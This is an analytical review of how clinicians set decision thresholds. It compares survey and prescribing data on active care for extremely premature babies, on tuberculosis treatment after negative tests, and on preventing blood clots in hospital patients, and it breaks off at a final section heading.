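Babies born before 26 weeks of pregnancy often die or survive with severe health problems. Staff and parents must choose between active care (intensive treatment before and after birth) and palliative care, which ends in the baby's death. *Healthcare professionals interpersonal variability and determinants of medical decision thresholds* (Girard, Collinot and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about this choice, conducted in early 2020 among 85 midwives, obstetricians and paediatricians at the Port-Royal maternity hospital. Three-quarters of the eligible staff took part, including every obstetrician.

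The unit's protocol already classed active care as impossible, unreasonable, reasonable or systematic. Parents could still choose active care if it was classed as "unreasonable" and decline it if it was "reasonable", but they could not refuse it if it was "systematic". The researchers asked each person what chance of healthy survival marked each category. They defined healthy survival as survival without severe illness as a newborn, such as a serious brain haemorrhage or lung disease.

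| Active care is | Median threshold | Middle half of staff | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible below | 15% | 10% to 30% | 0% to 70% |
| Unreasonable below | 35% | 30% to 50% | 10% to 80% |
| Reasonable above | 60% | 50% to 70% | 15% to 100% |
| Systematic above | 80% | 70% to 90% | 30% to 100% |

For a baby with a 50% chance of healthy survival, one member of staff would rule out active care and another would insist on it. Five people set the threshold for ruling out active care at 0%, so they would never rule it out, and twelve set the threshold for insisting on it at 100%. Less extreme answers also reflect quite different weightings of benefit and harm. By the treatment formula, someone who rules out active care below a 10% chance of healthy survival values a healthy survival at nine times the harm of intensive care that fails to achieve one. For someone who rules it out below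 30%, the figure is 2.3 times.

The staff's thresholds showed no significant link to how optimistic they were about these babies. The researchers asked them to estimate the chance of healthy survival in five situations. For a baby born in the first half of the 23rd week and weighing 500 to 600 grams, the median estimate was 10%. A quarter of the staff said 1% or less, and another quarter said between 20% and 62.5%. When the researchers divided the staff into four groups by this estimate, the median threshold for calling active care reasonable was 60% in the three more pessimistic groups and 50% in the most optimistic. That difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers found no significant link for the other thresholds and situations either.

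With only about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest link between thresholds and estimates. But if the two are unrelated, disagreements about them can compound each other. For babies born at 25 weeks, the middle half of the estimates ran from 45% to 75%. A clinician who estimates 45% and calls active care reasonable only above 70% would advise against it, while one who estimates 75% and considers active care systematic above 70% would not let the parents refuse.

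Some of the staff found the questions strange. They were used to thinking in weeks of pregnancy, and when asked about prognostic thresholds, a few said they "don't think about it like that". Part of the spread may therefore come from people putting a number on something they had never quantified.

### Differences between countries

*A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds* (Ebell, Locatelli and Senn, 2015) provides the clearest comparison between countries in general medicine. The researchers gave their online vignettes to 200 American and Swiss clinicians. Because the clinicians could also choose to test, the point at which half of them began treating is a test-treatment threshold, although the researchers call it a treatment threshold. One of the conditions was acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, such as a heart attack.

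| Condition and threshold | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, test | 4.5% | 32% |
| Influenza, test-treatment | 55% | 68% |
| Acute coronary syndrome, test | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Acute coronary syndrome, test-treatment | 76% | 58% |
| Pneumonia, test-treatment | 48% | 64% |

American and Swiss doctors' thresholds differed by more than chance could readily explain in only two cases, the test threshold for influenza and the test-treatment threshold for acute coronary syndrome. Neither country's doctors were consistently more cautious. The Americans began testing for influenza at a much lower probability than the Swiss, but they wanted more certainty before treating suspected acute coronary syndrome without further tests.

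The influenza gap is so large that, if both groups had the same free and harmless test in mind, the American threshold would imply a benefit-harm ratio ten times the Swiss one. But the test may be more expensive or take longer in one country, which would raise the threshold there even if doctors in both countries valued patients' health identically. Ebell and colleagues also suspect that differences between the health systems explain the gap.

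Two of the five vignettes, on deep vein thrombosis and urinary infection, gave results that the researchers could not easily interpret, perhaps because of poor wording. If so, wording may also have shifted the thresholds in the other three. The journal later published a *Correction*, but it only replaces a urinary infection graph that had been printed in place of the influenza graph.

For extremely premature babies, the size of national differences depends on whether thresholds are measured in weeks of pregnancy or in the chance of a good outcome. Wilkinson, Verhagen and Johansson (2018), in *Thresholds for resuscitation of extremely preterm infants*, surveyed 162 neonatologists, doctors who specialise in newborns, in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands. They asked about the "grey zone", where a doctor would follow the parents' wishes for or against resuscitation. For most Swedish respondents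 it covered roughly the week after 22 completed weeks of pregnancy, for most British ones the week after 23, and for most Dutch ones the two weeks after 24. But doctors in the three countries required similar chances of a good outcome.

In that survey, Girard and colleagues report, the median threshold below which doctors considered active care impossible was about a 10% chance of survival without severe disability in Sweden and 5% in England and the Netherlands. The median threshold above which they considered it systematic was 50% in Sweden, 30% in England and 25% in the Netherlands. The Swedish doctors, who were willing to treat babies born earliest in pregnancy, asked for better odds than the Dutch, who started latest. Perhaps the Swedish doctors expected babies of the same gestational age to do better than the Dutch doctors did.

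The Paris thresholds of 15% and 80% are higher than all of these. The French researchers suggest that this may help explain why French hospitals offer active care before 26 weeks less often than hospitals in comparable countries. Of the other three countries, Sweden has both the most active care and the highest thresholds, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The percentages are not strictly comparable, since one team asked about severe illness in newborns and the other about severe disability. A single hospital also can't represent France, where the share of these pregnancies receiving active care ranges from 20% to 80% between regions.

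### Differences between professions and between colleagues

Within the Paris unit, paediatricians were more willing than obstetricians or midwives to provide active care. Their median threshold for calling it reasonable was 45%, compared with 50% for obstetricians and 60% for midwives. For systematic care, the median was 70% for paediatricians and 80% for the other two professions. The professions did not differ detectably on when they considered active care impossible or unreasonable. Women gave higher thresholds than men, but nearly all the midwives were women, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers excluded midwives.

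The mix of professions does not explain the gap between Paris and the other countries. Even the Paris paediatricians' 70% is well above the 50% of the Swedish neonatologists, whose job is most similar.

A larger British survey also found differences between professions. Di Stefano, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Viability and thresholds for treatment of extremely preterm infants*, asked 336 neonatal staff for the earliest point, in weeks of pregnancy, at which they would offer active care if parents wanted it. Among registrars and fellows, most of them doctors still in training, 58% chose exactly 22 weeks, compared with 42% of consultants and 22% of specialist nurses.

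Workplace explains part of this difference, because more of the junior doctors worked in intensive care units, where staff of every rank tended to choose earlier limits. But within those units, 70% of the junior doctors chose 22 weeks, compared with 48% of everyone else. Di Stefano and colleagues suggest that senior staff may have seen more bad outcomes or be more attached to older guidance. The professions gave similar answers about the latest point at which they would withhold active care at the parents' request.

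The use of whole weeks may conceal smaller disagreements. Four-fifths of the answers about the earliest point fell on the first day of a week, although a baby's prospects do not change suddenly when a new week begins. Even so, answers ranged from 21 weeks and 4 days to exactly 24 weeks.

The data on premature babies are the only ones here that allow a comparison of all three kinds of difference for one decision.

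| Active care is | Medians: Netherlands, England, Sweden, Paris | Medians in Paris: paediatricians, obstetricians, midwives | Middle half of all Paris staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible below | 5%, 5%, 10%, 15% | No detectable difference | 10% to 30% |
| Systematic above | 25%, 30%, 50%, 80% | 70%, 80%, 80% | 70% to 90% |

Colleagues in one hospital disagree more about when to rule out active care than typical clinicians in different countries do. The thresholds of the middle half of the Paris staff span 20 percentage points, while the national medians are within 10 points of each other. Countries differ more on when to insist on active care. Their medians span 55 points, though the gap between Paris and Sweden accounts for 30 of those. Profession matters less than the individual or the country, with the Paris medians for different professions at most 10 points apart. Wilkinson and colleagues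 also found that individual neonatologists varied widely in the odds they required.

The staff at Port-Royal discuss each baby's case as a group. An obstetrician and a paediatrician then talk to the parents, who share in the decision, so no single person's threshold determines the baby's care. But the staff's estimates of a baby's chances affect how they describe the situation, and Girard and colleagues worry that what parents hear may depend on who talks to them.

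## Do thresholds follow from clinicians' own estimates of harm and benefit?

Differences in values may explain why clinicians disagree with each other, but not why a clinician's threshold would conflict with that clinician's own estimates of harm and benefit. Most of the evidence on such conflicts concerns tuberculosis. Some researchers have compared clinicians' thresholds with the thresholds their own estimates imply. Others have checked whether thresholds at least fall when a missed case would do more harm.

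### Three surveys on tuberculosis

Laboratories often test for tuberculosis of the lungs by examining a smear of sputum under a microscope, but this misses many cases. Growing the bacteria in a culture takes weeks and, according to Sreeramareddy and colleagues, detects no more than 60% of cases. Several national guidelines still recommended laboratory proof before treatment, while hospital doctors argued that most patients with typical symptoms should be treated even without it.

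In 2007, Paulin Basinga's team in Rwanda asked 18 clinicians and 10 public health officials how probable tuberculosis had to be before they would treat a patient with a negative smear. The median stated threshold was 52.5%. The team also asked how often the disease and the drugs kill or disable people, how bad those outcomes are and what treatment costs. The median threshold calculated from these answers was 11.9%. The prescriptive threshold, based on published data, was 2.7%.

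The group's stated threshold of 52.5% is right only if treating a healthy person is slightly worse than leaving a person with tuberculosis untreated. But the group's own estimates implied that a missed case was about seven times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The officials seem to have raised the stated threshold, since *Estimation of therapeutic threshold for tuberculosis using adapted nominal group technique* (Keter, Van Heerden and colleagues, 2025) gives 36.5% for the clinicians alone. Even that is three times the threshold calculated for the whole group.

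The 11.9% and the 2.7% are not directly comparable, because only the 11.9% accounts for cost and for how strongly people would regret each kind of mistake. In their review of tuberculosis thresholds, de Rooij and colleagues report that without cost and regret, the survey participants' own estimates produce a threshold of 2.8%, almost the same as the 2.7% from published data. The officials put the cost of treatment at $20 and the value of a life at $500, while the clinicians said $300 and $5,000. Treatment therefore cost about 4 to 6% of the value they placed on a life, which is enough by itself to raise a threshold of 2.8% to at least 6%.

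Moreira, Bisig and colleagues (2007), in *Weighing harm in therapeutic decisions in pulmonary tuberculosis*, put similar questions to 81 people in Ecuador, Laos, Nepal and Rwanda. Participants rated the overall harm of failing to treat someone with tuberculosis and of treating someone without it. The median ratio of the first harm to the second was 2 to 1, equivalent to a treatment threshold of 33%. When the researchers calculated the ratio from the participants' estimates of death and illness, it was 97 to 1, equivalent to a threshold of 1%.

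The final version of the survey, *Weighing harm in therapeutic decisions of smear-negative pulmonary tuberculosis* (2009), gives different calculated ratios for what appear to be the same 81 people. The ratio from their own estimates fell from 97 to 64, and the ratio from published data from 97 to 30. The corresponding thresholds are 1.5% and 3.2%, up from about 1%. A prescriptive threshold can therefore triple when researchers revise their calculation, although 3.2% is about a tenth of the 33% implied by the participants' overall ratings. The gap between the calculated ratios and the ratio implied by overall ratings was no smaller among more experienced participants.

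### Working through the South Asian calculation

Sreeramareddy and colleagues used nearly the same questionnaire with their 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and they report enough detail to reconstruct the result. The first quantity is the harm of missing a case. The median physician thought that 65 of every 100 untreated patients would die and another 20 would be left ill, and that the illness would cost them 25% of full health. If a death counts as 1, the harm per 100 missed cases is

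65 + (20 × 0.25) = 70

The second quantity is the harm of treating people who don't have tuberculosis. The median physician expected 10% of treated patients to have side effects. Of those, 8% would die and 15% would become ill. Multiplying these figures for each physician and then taking medians gives 0.7 deaths and 1.5 illnesses per 100 people treated. Physicians rated this kind of illness as a loss of 60% of full health, so the harm is

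0.7 + (1.5 × 0.60) = 1.6

The treatment threshold is then 1.6 / (1.6 + 70), or 2.2%. The same steps with published rates of death and illness give 5.6%.

| | Physicians' estimates | Published data |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 untreated patients | 65 | 55 |
| Illnesses per 100 untreated patients | 20 | 19 |
| **Harm per 100 missed cases** | **70** | **60** |
| Deaths per 100 people treated | 0.7 | 0.09 |
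| Illnesses per 100 people treated | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| **Harm per 100 unnecessary treatments** | **1.6** | **3.6** |
| Threshold from these medians | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Threshold the researchers report | 2.9% | 5.9% |

The reported thresholds are slightly higher because the researchers calculated the ratio of the two harms for each physician and then took the median, which can differ from the ratio of the median harms. Suppose three doctors put the harm of a missed case at 40, 70 and 80, and the harm of an unnecessary treatment at 2, 10 and 1. The medians are 70 and 2, a ratio of 35, but the doctors' own ratios are 20, 7 and 80, with a median of 20. In the survey, the ratio of medians is about 44 and the median ratio is 33.

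The calculation also counts all the harm of untreated tuberculosis as avoidable, although the drugs do not cure everyone. Treatment succeeded in about 90% of new cases in the three countries. Allowing for the failures raises the result only from 2.2% to about 2.5%.

The survey's much higher threshold of 25% was derived from physicians' ratings of harm. It is often described as their intuitive threshold, but nobody asked them for one. They rated the harm of each mistake on a ten-point scale, and the median ratings were 9 for a missed case and 3 for an unnecessary treatment. This 3-to-1 ratio is equivalent to a threshold of 25%.

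Such a scale can hardly produce a low threshold. A physician who rates a missed case at 10 and an unnecessary treatment at 1 has used the full range, and the threshold is still 9%. To match the calculated threshold of 2.9%, that physician would have to rate the missed case at 33. The interviewers did allow ratings above 10, but Sreeramareddy and colleagues acknowledge that the scale probably kept ratings low. The 33% from the four-country survey has the same weakness. Basinga's 52.5% came from a direct question, which avoids this problem, but only 28 people answered it.

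The overall ratings still carry some information, because both methods gave Indian physicians by far the lowest threshold. It was 11% from their overall ratings and 0.9% from their detailed estimates, compared with 33% and 5.6% in Pakistan and 42% and 4.5% in Bangladesh. Seven Bangladeshi physicians rated the harm of unnecessary treatment at zero, and six rated the harm of a missed case at zero, so some of them may not have understood the question. The participants were also young, with a median of three years' experience, and had treated few tuberculosis patients.

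### Are the estimates wrong, or the way clinicians combine them?

In all three surveys, putting the clinicians' own beliefs about tuberculosis into the formula produces a low threshold, so mistaken beliefs don't explain their high thresholds.

| Source of the threshold | Rwanda | Four countries | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | 52.5% | 33% | 25% |
| Own estimates of death and illness | 2.8% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
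| Published data | 2.7% | 3.2% | 5.9% |

De Rooij and colleagues conclude from such figures that the gap arises when clinicians turn their estimates into a threshold. That seems right, but the estimates were also inaccurate. The South Asian physicians overestimated deaths from the drugs about eightfold, and those in the four-country survey about tenfold. The South Asian physicians also underestimated non-fatal harm nearly fourfold. This second error mattered more because non-fatal harm is much more common than death, so their calculated threshold was below the prescriptive one.

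Uncertainty in the published data doesn't fully explain the gap either. Studies of tuberculosis drugs report death rates between 0.02% and 0.4% and rates of illness between 1.8% and 12.5%. Even with the highest rates for the drugs and the lowest for the untreated disease, the South Asian calculation gives a threshold of 13%, about half the 25% from the physicians' overall ratings.

Clinicians may be bad at combining small probabilities with large harms, which is how the researchers in all three surveys interpret the gap. Or clinicians may be considering harms that the questionnaires left out. Besides the delay in diagnosing other diseases, de Rooij and colleagues point to the burden that overtreatment puts on clinics already short of staff and money. They argue that the formula might match clinicians' thresholds if researchers included such harms.

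If the harm of a missed case is 70 per 100 patients, a threshold of 25% requires the harm of an unnecessary treatment to be about 23 per 100. The questionnaire accounts for 1.6 of that, so the harms it omits would have to be as bad as 21 or 22 deaths for every 100 people treated unnecessarily. Singini, Sanjase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical diagnosis of TB*, give some idea of how often another disease is present. They re-examined patients in Lusaka, Zambia, whose doctors had diagnosed tuberculosis from symptoms and X-rays. Among 222 in whom a repeat test found no tuberculosis, 46% had abnormal X-rays that did not look like tuberculosis. If a similar share of wrongly treated patients elsewhere had another lung disease, the delay in treating that disease would have to kill nearly half of those who had it to justify a threshold of 25%.

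A more promising explanation is that doctors can wait. The South Asian calculation compares treating a patient now with never treating them, but a doctor can usually see an untreated patient again in two weeks and start the drugs then. If the second visit would avoid nine-tenths of the harm of a missed case, the harm of not treating today falls from 70 to 7 and the threshold rises from 2.2% to 19%. Doctors who think this way could reasonably set thresholds not far below 25%.

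Neither explanation easily justifies a threshold above 50%. The Rwandan participants had already included cost and regret in their estimates, which still implied that missing a case was seven times as bad as treating unnecessarily. A threshold of 52.5% would make sense only if further harms made unnecessary treatment worse than a missed case. Regret also doesn't reliably raise thresholds. In South Asia, including it lowered the calculated threshold from 2.9% to 2.0%, because physicians felt somewhat worse about a death from withheld treatment than about a death from unnecessary drugs.

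### Letting clinicians choose the harms

Researchers may have been leaving out harms that clinicians care about, but they can ask clinicians to list them, as Keter and colleagues did with 123 health professionals in South Africa and Lesotho. In groups, they named every harm they could think of from treating someone without tuberculosis or failing to treat someone with it. After discussing the list, each person divided 100 points among the harms by importance. The share of points given to the harms of unnecessary treatment is that person's threshold. For a stable patient at a clinic, the estimated threshold was 37.7%.

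Keter and colleagues compare this with Basinga's calculated and prescriptive thresholds and conclude that death, illness and cost are not enough to determine a threshold. But dividing up points is also an overall judgement and shares some of the weaknesses of the ten-point scale. Nobody multiplied a harm by how often it happens, so a rare death from the drugs could receive as many points as a common death from the disease. The order of discussion may also have affected the thresholds. Groups that began with the harms of unnecessary treatment had a threshold of 40%, compared with 33% for the others. For people found by screening in the community, the figures were 42% and 32%.

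The researchers also gave 130 professionals ten vignettes of clinic patients and asked whether they would treat each one. Unlike the earlier vignettes, these did not include the probability of tuberculosis. Separate experts estimated it, as did the participants. The revealed threshold was 27.7% using the experts' estimates and 62.1% using the participants' own.

Over the ten cases, participants' estimates of the probability of tuberculosis averaged 68%, while the experts' averaged 36%. In one case the experts said 2% and the participants 47%. Keter and colleagues suspect that some participants raised their estimates to justify a decision to treat, in which case the 62.1% threshold is too high. If the participants believed their estimates, they needed to be quite certain before treating, even though they appeared willing to treat on slight evidence.

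### Treatment after a negative test

With a low threshold, a negative test would often not be enough reason to withhold treatment. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* estimates that 17% of Ugandan patients with HIV, suspicious symptoms and a negative smear had tuberculosis. Xpert, a rapid genetic test, is more sensitive than a smear. De Rooij and colleagues put the sensitivity of such tests at 73 to 91% and their specificity at 96 to 98%. With those figures, a negative Xpert result lowers a 17% probability to between 2% and 5%. That range is close to the calculated thresholds and far below the ones clinicians state.

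Some doctors do treat such patients. The same paper describes 90 Ugandans who began treatment after a negative smear. Only 18 had a positive Xpert result, while 22 had a negative one and 50 started treatment without the test, although it was available. We can't infer a threshold from these figures because they leave out the patients doctors chose not to treat.

*Factors associated with tuberculosis treatment initiation among bacteriologically negative individuals* (Kim, Can and colleagues, 2025) covers untreated patients as well as treated ones. It combines records of 15,121 adults in 13 countries whose first test for tuberculosis, either a smear or a genetic test, was negative. Doctors treated 477 of them, or 3.2%. The share ranged from 1% in Belarus, where one of 97 patients was treated, to 17% in Zimbabwe.

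This low rate may reflect patients who had very little chance of tuberculosis, rather than high thresholds, since two-fifths of them had no cough. Doctors did respond to evidence of disease. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of treatment were 4.6 times as high for patients with a cough as for those without. The odds were also 23% lower after a negative Xpert than after a negative smear. Xpert is more sensitive, so a negative result is stronger evidence against the disease. Kim and colleagues had no information about why doctors made their decisions, so it is unclear whether a doctor in Zimbabwe has a lower threshold than one in Belarus or sees patients who are more likely to be ill.

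The Lusaka patients show how much the threshold affects whether treatment looks like a mistake. The repeat test detected tuberculosis in only six of 228 people, or 2.6%, and Singini and colleagues conclude that doctors often diagnose the disease in people who don't have it. Expert readers thought the X-rays of another 80 were consistent with tuberculosis, so the true share is probably higher. Treating someone with a normal X-ray and a negative test is clearly a mistake if the threshold is 25%, but it may be a close call if the threshold is 2.9%.

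The choice of threshold changes which kind of error seems to do more harm overall. van Lieshout Titan, Dodd and colleagues (2026) estimate that in 2023, doctors in 111 low- and middle-income countries wrongly diagnosed tuberculosis in 2.05 million people and missed it in 1 million, assuming that a quarter of those examined had the disease. If a missed case is 16 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, as in the South Asian calculation from published data, the missed cases would have done about eight times as much harm in total. The Rwandans' threshold of 52.5% implies a ratio at which the unnecessary treatments would have done more than twice as much harm as the missed cases.

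### Sicker patients, lower thresholds

Clinicians could misjudge the level of a threshold and still adjust it sensibly from one patient to the next. Boyles, Locatelli and colleagues (2017) tested this in the South African study mentioned earlier, *Determining clinical decision thresholds for HIV-positive patients suspected of having tuberculosis*. They used 165 replies to estimate a treatment threshold for each of six online vignettes.

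| Patient with HIV and possible tuberculosis | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital, disease outside the brain | 79.6% | 3.4% |
| Outpatient, disease in the lungs | 74.5% | 29.1% |
| Meningitis | 51.4% | 0% |

Every threshold was lower when the patient was unstable. Tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, and the thresholds for it were lower than those for the other hospital patients. The 0% threshold can't be literally right, because it would mean treating people who certainly don't have the disease. The actual threshold was presumably too low for the vignettes to measure.

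The changes are also very large. A threshold of 79.6% implies that an unnecessary treatment is nearly four times as bad as a missed case, while 3.4% implies that a missed case is 28 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The option to wait probably explains much of this difference. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* interprets the 51.4% threshold as the probability below which clinicians would rather watch a stable patient than start treatment. An unstable patient may die before the doctor can reconsider, so the choice is close to the one in the formula, between treatment now and no treatment. The hospital threshold for such patients, 3.4%, is also close to the thresholds calculated in the three surveys.

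Even if doctors can wait, a threshold of 79.6% is hard to justify. The South Asian physicians estimated that unnecessary treatment causes 1.6 deaths per 100 people. If they are right, delaying treatment for 100 stable patients with tuberculosis would have to cause less than half a death to justify the threshold. Tuberculosis drugs may be more harmful for people with HIV, which would make the threshold less extreme.

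De Rooij and colleagues reprint these results along with the thresholds for ordering an Xpert test, and one entry must be a misprint. For a stable patient with possible meningitis, they give a treatment threshold of 51.4% and a test-treatment threshold of 0.7%. A doctor who would withhold treatment at a 40% chance of disease when no test exists would not treat without testing at 1%. Someone probably printed the proportion 0.7, meaning 70%, as a percentage.

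The other numbers support this. Solving the formulas for the two testing thresholds with 51.4%, 70% and the same row's test threshold of 2.2% gives a test sensitivity of about 55% and a specificity of about 99%. The rows for tuberculosis outside the brain imply a sensitivity of about 88%, but Xpert is less sensitive in spinal fluid, and the meningitis paper reports a sensitivity as low as 58% in people with HIV. The misprint doesn't affect the treatment thresholds, which Boyles and colleagues estimated first and then used to calculate the others.

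Keter and colleagues found a smaller shift in the same direction. People found by screening in the community are usually less ill than those who come to a clinic, so waiting is safer for them. The revealed threshold was 37.7% for the community vignettes and 27.7% for the clinic ones. But the difference vanished when the researchers used participants' own probability estimates, which gave thresholds of 60.5% and 62.1%. The groups that divided up points also gave nearly the same threshold for both settings, perhaps because they always did the community exercise right after the clinic one.

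### Changing the benefit-harm ratio

Boyles and colleagues varied the patient's condition and left clinicians to judge how this affected the stakes. In the 2014 experiment described earlier, Djulbegovic and colleagues varied the stakes directly by changing the figures for the benefit and harm of treatment. The 41 participants read the three embolism cases and three about acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer.

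| Benefit relative to harm | Would treat embolism | Would treat leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100% | 88% |
| Middle | 98% | 66% |
| Lowest | 39% | 20% |

For leukaemia too, fewer doctors chose to treat as the ratio fell, as the threshold model predicts. But the leukaemia vignettes described the risk of relapse without giving a number, so doctors may have disagreed about the probability of relapse as well as the harms and benefits of treatment. Also, only 16 of the 41 doctors had ever treated the disease.

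The doctors also rated how much they would regret withholding a treatment that would have helped and giving one that was unnecessary. These ratings determine each doctor's benefit-harm ratio and therefore a calculated threshold. For embolism, the median ratio was 5.3 in the most favourable case, 3.2 in the middle one and 0.98 in the least favourable, which correspond to thresholds of 16%, 24% and 51%. With the probability fixed at 50%, the median doctor should treat in the first two cases and be almost indifferent in the third, which is close to what the group did. In the least favourable case, 31 of the 41 doctors made the decision their ratings implied.

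These results look much better than those from the tuberculosis surveys, but the task was easier. Doctors gave each mistake one overall rating, much like the South Asian physicians' ratings of 9 and 3, and did not have to work it out from rates of death and illness. The experiment shows that doctors' decisions roughly agree with their overall sense of how serious each mistake is, though the surveys show that this sense can be far from what their detailed estimates imply.

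Djulbegovic and colleagues also compared doctors' decisions with the thresholds calculated from the figures in the vignettes. They report that expected utility predicted the decisions less well than the regret ratings or a model combining the two. But in all six vignettes, the number of doctors whose choice matched expected utility is the same as the number who treated. In the least favourable embolism case, for example, both numbers were 16. Treatment apparently had the higher expected utility every time, even in the vignettes designed to make it unattractive.

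The experiment can't show whether doctors withhold treatment when withholding it has the higher expected utility, because it included no such case. A doctor who treated everyone without reading the figures would have agreed with the formula perfectly. The formula also didn't require the fall from 98% to 39%. A doctor who accepted the figures and followed the formula would have had a higher threshold in the least favourable case, but still no higher than 50%, and would have treated all three embolism patients.

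The 25 doctors who withheld treatment in that case must have weighed the stakes differently from the researchers, doubted the figures or rejected the rule. Djulbegovic and colleagues favour the last explanation, because they had told participants the probability above which treatment was justified, and 29 of the 41 said they understood formal decision analysis. But they gave that threshold just before the middle vignette, where all but one of the doctors treated the embolism. Most refusals came in the least favourable case, where doctors had to work out the new threshold themselves.

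## Do clinicians act on the thresholds they state?

Hospital doctors often give patients a small daily dose of an anticoagulant to prevent blood clots. In the survey by Mittman and colleagues, 214 doctors at the Cleveland Clinic's hospitals in Ohio and Florida said how likely a clot had to be before they would call the risk high. The median answer was 5%. In a 2024 preprint, the researchers compared the answers with the records of 41,036 patients at the same hospitals. Fewer than 1 in 200 had a risk that high, yet doctors gave preventive drugs to 48% of patients when they used a risk calculator and to 76% when they didn't.

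The journal version, published in 2026, keeps the survey but uses 47,889 earlier patients and a newer risk model. Both versions compare the doctors' answers with thresholds from three other sources. The first is a decision analysis, with and without the cost of treatment. The second is the cut-off at which the risk model best separates patients who get clots from those who don't. The third is the Padua score, which counts four points as high risk. The researchers converted that cut-off into a probability.

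| Source of threshold | 2024 threshold | Patients above it | 2026 threshold | Patients above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors asked what risk is high | 5% | under 0.5% | 5% | not reported |
| Doctors asked how many they would treat per clot prevented | 5.4% | under 0.5% | 5.4% | 3% |
| Decision analysis, counting cost | 1.0% | 7% | 1.0% | 30% |
| Decision analysis, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 75% | 0.3% | 100% |
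| Best cut-off for the risk model | 0.52% | 31% | 0.9% | 35% |
| Padua score of four | 0.52% | 31% | 1.5% | 19% |
| Doctors' prescribing | 0.55% | 29% | 1.25% | 26% |

The revealed threshold more than doubled between versions, but a similar share of patients had risks above it in both. A risk of 1% was much rarer in the first group than in the second, so the increase probably reflects the new model or the different patients more than any difference in how willing doctors were to prescribe.

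In both versions, the stated thresholds are far above the revealed one. The median doctor said they were willing to treat 50 patients to prevent one clot. If the drug prevents 37% of clots, a doctor who treats at a risk of 0.55% treats about 490 patients to prevent one clot.

Patients probably benefit from this inconsistency. Mittman and colleagues estimate that with no preventive drugs, 17.8 of every 1,000 patients would have a clot or a major bleed, counting the two as equally bad. Treating only patients with a risk above 5.4% would lower this to 17.4, while treating all those above 1% would lower it to 15.9. The best threshold may be even lower, since *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis for medical inpatients*, an English decision analysis, concludes that treating all eligible medical inpatients is very probably the most cost-effective policy.

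### Two questions that should have the same answer

The median doctor would treat at most 50 patients to prevent one clot. Dividing 1/50 by the drug's efficacy of 37% gives the reported 5.4%. The preprint's methods section describes multiplying them instead, which would give 0.74%. The journal version correctly describes dividing but lists the efficacy as 46%, which would give 4.3%, although the article still reports 5.4%.

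The doctors' median answers to the two questions were similar, at 5% and 5.4%, but the correlation between each doctor's two answers was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.09), where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. Even at the top of that interval, a doctor's answer to one question would account for less than 1% of the variation in answers to the other. The similar medians therefore don't show that individual doctors have a threshold they can express in either form.

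This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know a particular doctor's threshold. If both questions measure the same threshold equally reliably, each with its own random error, the correlation between them equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between doctors. That share would be at most 9%. The questions may instead measure different things, a possibility that Jacobs and colleagues raise about methods of estimating thresholds in general. A survey that asked only the first question would have reported thresholds from 1% to 10%, and readers could not have known that the second question ranks the same doctors quite differently.

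The agreement between the medians is also partly luck. The mean number of patients that doctors would treat was 87, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.1%, while the median was 50. Using the 46% efficacy figure would also have widened the gap between the two medians.

The correlation is also imperfect evidence, because the slider for the first question stopped at 10%. A quarter of the doctors would treat no more than 20 patients per clot prevented, which implies a threshold of at least 13.5%. The limit would weaken a correlation but not eliminate it, because doctors with very high thresholds should still have chosen answers near the top of the slider.

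Extreme thresholds are a bigger concern, because the researchers used Pearson's correlation, which a few extreme values can distort. They excluded two doctors who would treat 2,000 and a million patients to prevent one clot, but those answers convert to thresholds close to zero and would have had little influence. The smallest answers produce the extreme thresholds. At least one doctor would treat only one patient per clot prevented, which converts to an impossible risk of 270%. A moderate relationship among the other doctors could therefore have gone undetected. Correlating the doctors' ranks would have been safer. The main text of the journal version doesn't mention the correlation.

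### Did the doctors mean 5%?

The median answer to the first question was the midpoint of the slider, where someone with no number in mind might well put the marker. The scale was also far too coarse for the risks involved. The question asked about clots during the hospital stay, which occurred in 226 of 98,661 patients (0.2%) at the Cleveland Clinic, according to a report published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024). Every plausible threshold lay in roughly the bottom tenth of the slider, and nobody chose a number below 1%.

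The risk calculator, by contrast, predicts clots over 14 days, including those that appear after the patient goes home. A 5% risk during the stay alone would mean a higher risk over 14 days, so putting both thresholds on the same scale would widen the gap.

Doctors may also treat patients whose risk they wouldn't call high, despite the guidelines, because a doctor who thinks the drugs are harmless has little reason to withhold them. Moss, Martinez and colleagues (2022) interviewed clinicians at the same hospitals for *Physicians' Views on Utilization of an Electronic Health Record–Embedded Calculator*, and some saw no disadvantage in the drugs.

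The slider and the word "high" can't explain the whole gap, because the second question had neither. It asked doctors to type in the number of patients they would be willing to treat to prevent one clot. Treating at most 50 implies a threshold of 2% even if doctors assumed that the drug prevents every clot, and 2% is still above both revealed thresholds. But doctors may not have known how many patients usually have to be treated to prevent one clot, and they may have chosen 50 because it is a round number.

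Another explanation is that doctors do apply a threshold of about 5% but greatly overestimate the risk. One of the 14 clinicians whom Moss and colleagues interviewed thought that 5 to 10% of hospital patients get a clot, and estimated that over 90% receive preventive drugs. That clinician's practice is consistent with a 5% threshold, but the actual risk was 0.9% over 14 days. Another interviewee put the risk below 0.5% and reported prescribing less than before.

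This explanation works less well for doctors who used the calculator, since they saw the patient's calculated risk and still treated 48% of patients. But many of the interviewees thought the calculator underestimated risk for some patients, so a doctor could have seen 0.5% and acted on a higher estimate of their own.

### Prescribing with a 0.75% flag

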